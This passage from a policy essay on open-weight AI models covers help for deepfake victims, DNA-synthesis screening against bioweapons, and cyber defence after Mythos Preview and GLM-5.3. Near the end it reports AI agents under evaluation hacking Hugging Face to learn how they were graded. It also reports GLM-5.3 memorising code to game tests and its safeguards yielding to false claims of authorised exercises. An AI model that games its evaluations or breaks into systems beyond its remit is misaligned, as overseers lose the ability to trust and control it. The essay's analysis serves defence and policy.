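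### Help for victims

Support for victims works the same way whether the image came from a home computer, a paid site or a chatbot. It can limit how many people see the image and how long the victim deals with it alone, but it can't prevent the image from being made.

In Britain, children can send a sexual image of themselves to Report Remove, a service from the IWF and the helpline Childline. The IWF turns the image into a hash, a short code that platforms can use to recognise and block copies without storing the image. StopNCII does much the same for adults. Hashes work well when people keep sharing the same image, but less well against someone who has a model, because every newly generated image has a new hash.

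In the first half of 2026, Report Remove received 420 reports of images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that the images were not necessarily made with AI. Some of the increase may come from more children knowing about the service. The numbers measure how many children asked for help, and are weak evidence of how much harm that help prevented.

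Redress is harder to get. People in the EU can complain to the authorities about a banned system or go to court themselves, but to sue, a victim must be able to name a defendant. Victims can often do this when the image came from a classmate, a former partner or an app run by a registered company, but seldom when a stranger posted it on an anonymous forum.

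## Controlling materials and skills: the case of biology

A fake image can do harm as soon as someone sees it, but someone who gets a model's help with a biological weapon still has to obtain material and make living organisms behave as the text describes. Several barriers apply to these physical steps.

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) finds that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack, including a biological one, as a credible concern.

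Biological misuse has roughly five steps: working out what to make, getting genetic material or a sample, making it work in a laboratory, producing and releasing it, and causing an outbreak that health services fail to contain. The table sorts the main barriers the same way as for fraud.

| Barrier | Who runs it | Can someone with the weights avoid it? | Can it improve after release? | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
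| Refusal training | Developer, before release | Yes | Only in new models | Lost |
| Data filtering | Developer, before training | Partly, by supplying the missing documents | Only in new models | Weakened |
| Practical laboratory skill | Nobody | No, but good advice may reduce the need for it | No | Weakened |
| DNA-order screening | DNA suppliers | Can look for a supplier that doesn't screen | Yes | Weakened by AI design tools, then largely repaired |
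| Rules on holding dangerous pathogens | Governments and laboratories | Can look for another source | Yes | Intact |
| Disease surveillance, vaccines and hospital care | Health services | No | Yes | Intact |

Even an intact barrier may not stop a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a government biodefence scientist, who already had the skill and the material.

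### Skill that texts do not carry

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as keeping a cell culture free of contamination or recognising unhealthy cells. People usually learn it by practising, often beside someone who has it.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that this kind of knowledge limited past weapons programmes more than a shortage of information or equipment did. Her evidence includes interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. The Soviet programme had thousands of staff and a huge budget but still took years to get anthrax production working at a new plant, even with written protocols and experienced people from older facilities. She also argues that much of the skill belongs to teams that have worked together for a long time, and that secrecy hinders this teamwork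 by keeping specialists apart.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the usual example of a terrorist group that tried and failed to make biological weapons. It had money, laboratories and members with scientific training. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but the bacteria were a harmless vaccine strain and no one is known to have fallen ill. Its attempts to make botulinum toxin also failed. The cult did manage to make a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

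The case supports Ouagrham-Gormley's argument only in part. Aum's secrecy and erratic leadership did hold its scientists back, as she says. But they used a harmless strain because they lacked ordinary knowledge, and a well-informed adviser might have caught the mistake. We therefore can't learn from history how much of the barrier would remain for someone with a good AI model, and would need an experiment to find out.

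### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment, which ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to both language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

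The participants' five tasks represented the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They practised measuring small volumes, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured RNA. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without safety classifiers, so the conditions resembled unfiltered use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

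The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The secondary results were a little more favourable to the models:

- In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, though it met that standard among people who attended nearly every session.
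- The model group finished the cell culture task about six days earlier.
- When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, more of the model group completed 21 of them.
- An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the team devised after seeing the results, estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models did harm, to 2.62.

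Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits the idea that people learn some techniques better by watching. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture.

This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

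The results also cast some doubt on the tacit-knowledge argument. More than half of the novices without a language model learned to culture cells, a task that experts had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But all the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks, all in secret.

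Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case, because models, specialised biology tools and people's skill at using them are all improving. A model that made no mistakes with DNA sequences, for example, would remove one of the main obstacles they saw. The participants were also novices with four hours of training in using language models, and a trained biologist might get more out of the same model.

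The results apply fairly well to the open-weight models of that time. The trial included OpenAI's o3, and a maliciously trained version of gpt-oss, whose original weights became public that August, came close to o3 on biology tests. A new trial of late-2026 models would need more participants or easier intermediate goals, because another result of four against five would leave the question mostly unresolved.

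### What a DNA supplier checks

Laboratories order synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want as text. The supplier builds the molecule and posts it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe this step, at which a digital sequence becomes physical material, as the main point where someone can intercept misuse. A supplier that screens orders does roughly the following:

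1. Software compares the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous organisms and toxins. Specialists call a worrying match a sequence of concern.
2. The supplier checks who the customer is.
3. If the order contains a sequence of concern, staff look into whether the customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose. They can ask for more information, refuse the order or report it.
4. The supplier keeps a record, so that investigators can later find out who ordered what.

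*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent guidance from several governments and industry bodies consistently recommends this two-level approach, with an identity check for every customer and further questions only when the sequence warrants them. Most orders can therefore still be processed quickly. Under Britain's guidance, suppliers should also ask customers to update their information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

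Screening DNA orders has an advantage over many other checks on goods, because the order itself contains evidence of what it is for. The sequence often shows which organism it came from and what it does, whereas a sack of fertiliser looks the same whatever the buyer plans to do with it.

### Whether suppliers do it

Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, or under 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so. The share of DNA that is screened is probably much higher than 10%, because large suppliers are more likely to screen.

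A supplier that says it screens orders may still ship a dangerous one. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of DNA that together were enough to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 filled its orders, including 12 of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members commit to screening.

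The fault lay with customer checks as much as with software, because an identity check should have shown that the buyer had no laboratory. Turning the pieces into a virus would have taken the kind of skill that most of Hong and colleagues' participants lacked. But screening that stopped only two of 38 orders gives little protection against someone who has that skill.

Suppliers have commercial reasons not to be strict. Those that skip screening can offer lower prices and faster delivery, while the public gets most of the benefit of careful suppliers' work. Zakaria and colleagues cite analyses for Britain and the EU which found that the benefits of screening exceed its costs, but this doesn't help a company that loses orders to a less careful competitor. This competitive pressure probably explains why large suppliers have supported binding rules. Mehta and Hopkins add that big companies can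 comply more easily than small ones, so strict rules could also protect big companies from competition.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work and helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

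The last target matters a lot. Even with 80% coverage, someone who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid screening every time. Public lists of approved suppliers help honest buyers, but they also reveal which suppliers are not on them.

### A repair after the tool was public

Biologists use AI models to design new proteins, and many of these models are free to download. The models can make changes to much of a protein's sequence that are intended to preserve its function. Software that checks for similarity to known toxins may therefore miss a redesigned toxin.

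In a study led by Microsoft and published in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested how well four screening programs detected altered versions of proteins of concern. They used publicly available design tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 such proteins. The programs missed many of them, some programs far more than others. The researchers reported the problem confidentially to the software's makers, who developed upgrades over several months. After the upgrades, the programs caught about 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work.

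The study took place entirely on computers and nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been harmful. About 3% of the most plausible ones still got through.

The study shows that operators can repair a barrier they still control. Nobody could recall the design tools or add a refusal to every copy, but the screening companies could update their own software. The update works only at suppliers that install it, but there it works against anyone who places an order, and an attacker can't undo it by altering the design tool's weights.

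A later study tested whether the upgraded programs could still recognise the redesigned proteins in small pieces. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that two of the four reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, without further changes. Upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Zakaria and colleagues are less optimistic about the same results and regard short fragments as a significant challenge. Both readings are reasonable, since a supplier's protection depends on which program it bought.

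Google DeepMind has tried a different approach, a watermark for AI-designed proteins that does not spoil their function. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the watermark as a proof of concept. It could help a supplier recognise where a design came from. But people who run an open-weight design tool could leave it out, as they can with text and images, so an unmarked sequence would still need ordinary screening.

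### What the law requires

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on DNA screening. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes effect in stages, and fully from October 2027.

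The new policy's main change is verification. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) explains that suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework it replaces. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards, approve screening software and test suppliers with simulated suspicious orders. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

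These are strong incentives for universities, but they don't apply to private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of human-pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. A person working alone with an open-weight model is also unlikely to have federal funding, and will face the new checks only if the supplier applies them to private customers too. NTI says many suppliers may do this, although none is required to.

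Two bills in Congress would cover every supplier that sells in the United States. One is the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced in January. In June, researchers, security specialists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

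Mehta and Hopkins review the position elsewhere.

| Place | Rule | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers who want their orders |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 | All suppliers that make or sell DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of yearly turnover |
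| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| New Zealand | Bill, stalled over other provisions on genetic modification | Suppliers, if it passes |
| China and India | No national screening policy | Nobody, though some large Chinese suppliers follow the industry consortium's rules |

None of these places yet has a law in force that requires every supplier to screen every customer. American rules can still influence foreign companies, because the United States buys roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think American requirements could plausibly reduce risk from about half of global orders. That estimate is more plausible for a rule covering the whole American market than for one covering only federally funded buyers.

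### Split orders, benchtop machines and other routes

Even a supplier that screens well sees only its own orders. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as saying that someone could divide a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them from different companies. Better software at each company doesn't fully solve this. Suppliers would have to compare orders in some form, which raises problems of commercial secrecy and, between countries, of trust. The 2024 framework was due to require suppliers to look for short sequences that fit together, starting in October 2026, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

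Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, create much the same problem as open weights, because the owner no longer has to send each request to a company that can refuse it. The new policy is meant to build the company's check into new machines. They must not run any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised, and may work offline only under conditions that NIST has verified.

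This lock is more likely to hold than a refusal built into model weights, because copying a machine is expensive and its maker can design the hardware to resist changes. But the owner controls the equipment, so regulators will have to test whether owners can disable the lock. The rule also doesn't cover machines that laboratories already own. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace these machines but doesn't require it.

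Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA. Screening can't cover work that starts from an existing organism, which is one reason governments also control who may hold dangerous pathogens. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural epidemic. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats screening as one part of prevention, alongside detecting outbreaks, tracing their source and preparing to respond.

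### Evidence from explosives and drugs

Too few biological attacks have occurred to measure whether screening prevents them. Controls on precursors, the ordinary chemicals that people use to make explosives or illegal drugs, have a longer record.

Since 2021, stricter EU rules have limited sales of certain explosives precursors to the public and required sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. It is hard to say how many attacks such rules prevent, but a 2011 case shows how reporting can work. An American laboratory supplier reported a suspicious order from a student in Texas, and the FBI found that he was planning a bombing. A court later sentenced him to life in prison.

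In Norway the same year, Anders Breivik was not stopped. He had set up a farming business, which gave him a believable reason to buy fertiliser. Months before the attack, customs officials passed his name to the security service because of a purchase from a Polish chemicals dealer, but the service did not follow it up in time. His bomb in Oslo killed eight people, and he then shot 69 more dead on the island of Utøya. Aum had also used front companies to buy its chemicals. A DNA supplier that checks only whether a customer's company exists could be deceived in the same way.

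The best measurements come from methamphetamine. In May 1995, American authorities shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the drug's precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price roughly tripled, purity fell from about 90% to 20%, and hospital admissions related to the drug fell by about half. But the price returned to its earlier level within four months, and most of the other effects disappeared within about 18 months as producers found new sources.

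Supply controls can therefore greatly reduce harm, at least for a while. The effect may last longer in biology, because a would-be attacker has no market like the one for drugs, where steady income and many customers mean that someone will always pay to rebuild the supply. But the 1995 action worked because two companies dominated the supply, and there are hundreds of DNA suppliers. A drug shortage also does good even if it only halves consumption, but moderate success is not enough to rely on in biology, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

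### If machines do more of the work

One objection to relying on skill as a barrier is that automation will replace it. Robots can already carry out many laboratory procedures, and AI systems increasingly plan and correct experiments. Mehta and Hopkins think automated laboratories and AI agents add to the risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that technical barriers are falling rapidly and enforcement is not keeping up.

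The objection is largely right that better instructions, better images and automated equipment will tend to lower the skill barrier. No institution maintains that barrier, so nobody can restore it as models improve. The disagreement is about how quickly it will fall. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that in 2025 written advice had removed little of the difficulty, and a robot still needs someone to supply it, repair it and notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

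Automation doesn't weaken supply checks in the same way, because even a very good downloaded model can't make a supplier ship an order. But it can help someone write a more convincing application or look for a careless company, so checks that rely on the customer's written explanation will get weaker. Checks with a third party, such as calling a university's biosafety office on a number the supplier already has, will hold up better because, like call-backs used against fraud, they don't depend on what the applicant says.

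Misuse is easier to stop when someone else owns the equipment. Someone who pays an automated laboratory to run experiments avoids some of the manual work, but the laboratory can ask what the work is for and stop it. A person who owns the robots and an older DNA synthesizer has far fewer people to get past. Governments could therefore extend customer checks to automated laboratories now, while institutions still own most of this equipment.

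The supply barrier can also fail for lack of money or staff. NIST has to write the standards, approve the software and test the suppliers within about a year, but its duties under the new policy depend on the funds available. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that it was uncertain whether the money would arrive.

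## Defending the targets: the record on cyberattacks

Someone who wants to break into a computer network needs a model, a computer to run it on and a target with a weakness. They don't have to order anything from a supplier who could refuse them. Once a capable model's weights are public, the main barrier left is the target's own security, which every hospital, factory and town council has to maintain for itself.

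### Five defences at the target

An intrusion usually starts with a flaw in a program or a stolen password. The attacker takes control of one machine, moves to more valuable ones, and then steals data, or encrypts it and demands a ransom. The network's owner can interfere at each step.

A patch changes a program's code to remove a flaw. Once a machine has installed the patch, exploits for that flaw fail there, whether a person or a model wrote them.

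Access control limits who can log in and what each account can do. If the login also requires a physical security key, a well-written phishing email may get the attacker a password but won't get them the key.

Network separation limits how far an attacker can go from the first machine. It matters because large organisations can rarely keep every machine safe. If each of *n* machines has a chance *p* of having a usable flaw, and the machines are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

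$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attacker has an independent 2% chance of breaking into each of 100 machines, the chance of breaking into at least one is 87%. Halving the chance for each machine to 1% through better patching only lowers the overall chance to 63%. Real machines aren't independent, since the same staff look after many of them, but a large organisation should still assume that someone will get in somewhere. A hospital that keeps its scanners on a network that office computers can't reach will lose much less when that happens.

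Detection means recording what happens on the network and having someone respond when something looks wrong. A clerk's account that copies 10,000 patient files at night is suspicious whichever model is directing it. Recovery depends mostly on backups that the attacker can't reach. These let the owner restore the systems without paying a ransom, but they don't undo the theft of data.

Public weights affect some of these defences more than others.

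| Barrier | Who runs it | What a capable open model changes | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and refusals | Developer | Attackers can run a copy without them | Lost |
| Patching | Software makers and owners | Attackers can exploit a known flaw sooner | Weakened |
| Access control | Owner | Phishing gets cheaper, but a physical key still stops most of it | Intact |
| Network separation | Owner | Attackers can find a badly closed route faster | Intact |
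| Detection | Owner or a hired security firm | There is less time to respond | Weakened |
| Recovery | Owner | Very little, if the backups are offline | Intact |

As in the fraud example, an intact barrier protects only the organisations that have it.

### Project Glasswing and the shortage of repairs

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. Fasano and colleagues call it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave about 50 organisations access to the model so they could repair their own software before attackers had a comparable model.

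By late May, these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

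Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Repairs there were much slower.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 |
| High or critical, among those checked | 1,094 |
| High or critical, reported to the maintainers | 530 |
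| Patched, among those reported | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because a few maintainers asked to receive the model's findings directly.

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch, partly because the project was about six weeks old and Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Anthropic may also have missed some unannounced patches. But several maintainers told the company that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though that figure presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched.

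In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier finds something "fishy" about the data and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust results it won't publish in detail. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unfixed flaws, but without them outsiders can't check most of the total. It is reassuring that six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic's staff, confirmed 90.6% of the sample they checked as real.

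Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. Mozilla's experience suggests it does, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

Companies that repaired their own code did much better than the open-source projects. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They could change the code themselves, while a report to an open-source project has to wait for a maintainer. So the number of people available to fix flaws seems to have limited progress more than the quality of the model did. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, which helps defenders find more flaws but doesn't by itself add people to fix them.

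### Tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In July, shortly before Kimi K3's weights were due to become public, the British and American AI institutes tested the model together. They found that it was the most capable open model at cyberattacks so far but well behind the best American models, which they tested with safeguards off (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
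| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Times the model completed the attack, out of 10 | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| Chrome flaws (out of 41) for which it gained full control of the target program | – | 0 | About 20 |

Kimi K3 attempted all of this despite the safeguards. Its one complete attack is a more useful warning than its average result, because an attacker can try again. But the simulated network had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a well-monitored network, defenders could have noticed any of the nine failed attempts.

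GLM-5.3 was a bigger step. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August after its two-week delay, and on 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, about four months behind the American frontier. That gap is at the short end of the four to seven months AISI had measured for earlier open models.

Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's tests. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known flaws in Chrome's code in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 100 tasks drawn from other software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Glasswing had therefore given defenders a lead of just under five months over people with an open model.

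GLM-5.3's safeguards did very little to limit this. Falsely claiming to be taking part in an authorised exercise got past them 64% of the time, a second simple technique worked 92% of the time, and a copy of the model with its refusals removed complied every time. The test ran no code, so it measured how often the model complied, not whether the attacks would have worked.

Removing the refusals cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing time on the first attempt and barely reduced the model's ability. That is many times the cost for a small model, but a criminal group could easily afford it. Most groups wouldn't need to pay, because other developers published altered copies within days.

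Fasano and colleagues add that none of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The difference is partly due to access, since outsiders can't alter Claude's weights.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells security tools, so it may benefit if customers and governments see GLM-5.3 as dangerous. However, its main findings agree with those of other evaluators. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits. The security-testing company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a set of 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

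Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. It drew on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Comparing a program with a remembered clean copy is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. Tests based on published flaws, such as the Chrome one, may have a similar weakness.

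Memory can't explain everything GLM-5.3 has done, though. In one day, with less than an hour of an expert's attention, it found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The research group Epoch AI separately used the model to build a page that could read files on Firefox users' computers.

### Whether serious attacks followed

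In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the warnings had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3 had reached the level that made Mythos Preview seem alarming, and its weights had been public for over a month, yet nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thought that if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, there would have been more incidents but no sudden jump in danger.

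The lack of attacks attributed to open models is weak evidence about how often attackers use them, because a privately run model leaves no company records and the traces on a victim's network rarely identify a model. Lambert also pointed out that public reports mostly describe attacks with closed models. This could be true even if attackers used open models just as often.

Even a report that mentions open source can leave it unclear whether the attackers used a model with public weights. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that directs a model through a series of tasks, and an open-source agent can direct a closed model. The attack also came before the weights of GLM-5.3 were public.

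Later in October, so many critical flaws were disclosed, including PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, that people began to call the month Black October. At the end of the month, Lambert (2026) reconsidered in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert largely keeps to the earlier view but is "nervous about it", and accepts that calling the outcome fine understates the disruption for anyone who wasn't expecting it.

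The disclosures don't refute Lambert's argument. Someone who discloses a flaw has usually told the people who can repair it, so many disclosures are partly a sign that defenders are busy. Thefts are more direct evidence of harm. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity Monday* that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost $6.34 billion that autumn. But as Lambert notes, cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed.

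Nanos and colleagues also list recent breaches at the password manager 1Password and at Cloud One, a US Air Force computing service. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain, though some of their extra work may have come from the newly disclosed flaws. A list of incidents can't show how many there would have been without AI, or whether the attackers used open models.

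So far, the record supports Lambert's prediction of an acceleration better than a prediction of sudden collapse, but an acceleration could still do serious harm. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* points out that no single difficult task holds most cybercrime back. Criminals therefore gain a lot from a private model that is merely competent at many tasks, because one person can supervise several agents that break in, stay hidden and spread through the network. If each criminal can attack ten times as many organisations with familiar methods, those without good security practice will suffer badly.

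### Why a discovered flaw can help either side

A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and specialists disagree about who will gain more. Defenders have a large structural advantage because, when they find a flaw, the software's maker can protect every user with one patch, which works whatever model later attackers use. An attacker who finds the same flaw has to use it against one target after another, and each use risks revealing it.

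Developers can also search their code for flaws before they release it. Anthropic expects this to make important software far more secure in the long run, after a dangerous period in which people find flaws faster than they repair them.

The advantage depends on users installing the patch. One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, encryption software that billions of devices use. An attacker could have exploited it to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. WolfSSL's developers have fixed it, but the fix doesn't protect a router or a factory sensor until the device's manufacturer sends an update and somebody installs it.

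A patch can make devices that haven't installed it less safe, because it shows attackers where the flaw is. Finding the flaw from a patch used to take a scarce specialist. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* describes tests in which Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without having the source code.

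GLM-5.3 can also do some of this work, and in one of Anthropic's tests it did so for $20.40 on a publicly known flaw. If a program runs on a million machines and 95% of them install a patch promptly, the other 50,000 remain open to the same exploit, which at that price costs the attacker about 0.04 cents per machine. The real cost is higher because the attacker still has to find those machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but even a small share of unpatched machines can be worth attacking.

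In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months. Chmura also expected Mythos Preview to shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack.

Some machines may never get a patch. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) gives the example of an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated other software on it, which depends on something older than the iPhone. Ellis, who founded the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd, also blames slow approval, since a company may need a committee and a budget to change its systems, while an attacker can use a model without either.

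The committees do have a purpose, because a bad update can halt an organisation's work as effectively as an attack can. Nanos and colleagues list a halt to flights after the US aviation authority upgraded a router, and a reported outage during an upgrade at the National Security Agency. They conclude that cybersecurity remedies have so far done more harm than the problems they were meant to fix, but this is hard to reconcile with the $6.34 billion theft on the same list. A more modest conclusion is that owners who patch quickly also need a way to reverse a bad update. Where they can't patch, they can disconnect the machine from the internet or separate it from the rest of the network. Anthropic similarly argues for secure default settings, a second identity check at login and full logs, which help even when a patch comes too late.

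The balance therefore differs between targets. A browser that updates itself probably becomes safer when everyone has a model that finds flaws, because its maker has the staff to fix them and the patch reaches most users within days. A water company with 20-year-old control systems and no security staff becomes less safe, at least until it replaces or isolates those systems. Publishing the weights gives both defenders the model, but only the browser's maker can do much with it.

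Paying for the repairs is a separate problem. Nanos and colleagues expect AI companies to earn more than $50 billion from cyber defence in 2027, and describe them as creating the disease and selling the vaccine. Large companies can buy that protection, but volunteer maintainers and small public bodies mostly can't. Z.ai has offered to scan open-source projects, and Anthropic is funding help for maintainers who have to sort through reports.

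An article on Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should concentrate on improving security instead of requiring guardrails or banning exports. The security advice is sound whether or not restrictions work, because the same defences also stop attackers who use closed models or no model at all. But the backlog of unfixed flaws is also a reason to delay a release, since an extra month helps defenders most when they have many known flaws left to fix.

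### Open models as a tool for defenders

The break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest case of an open model helping a defender in an emergency. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) explains that hundreds of agents OpenAI was evaluating got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open model, when American models declined to help with the investigation.

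Refusals caused the problem here, because a request to explain malicious code looks much the same whether it comes from the victim or the attacker. A victim can run an open model without asking permission or sending evidence to another company. In this case, one of the companies that sold a suitable closed model had also built the agents that broke in.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, The Next Web reports. Delangue has an interest in the question because Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Also, one investigation after a break-in doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers overall.

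Closed-model companies can meet part of the same need. Anthropic, for example, lets security professionals apply to use its models without some of the safeguards. This works for a company that applies before an attack, but a small organisation may not think to apply until it is under attack and needs help right away.

Open models have also helped defenders find flaws. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in Linux and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai could have found these without publishing any weights, because its staff have access to the models. Public weights matter more to an organisation that wants to search code it can't show to an outside company.

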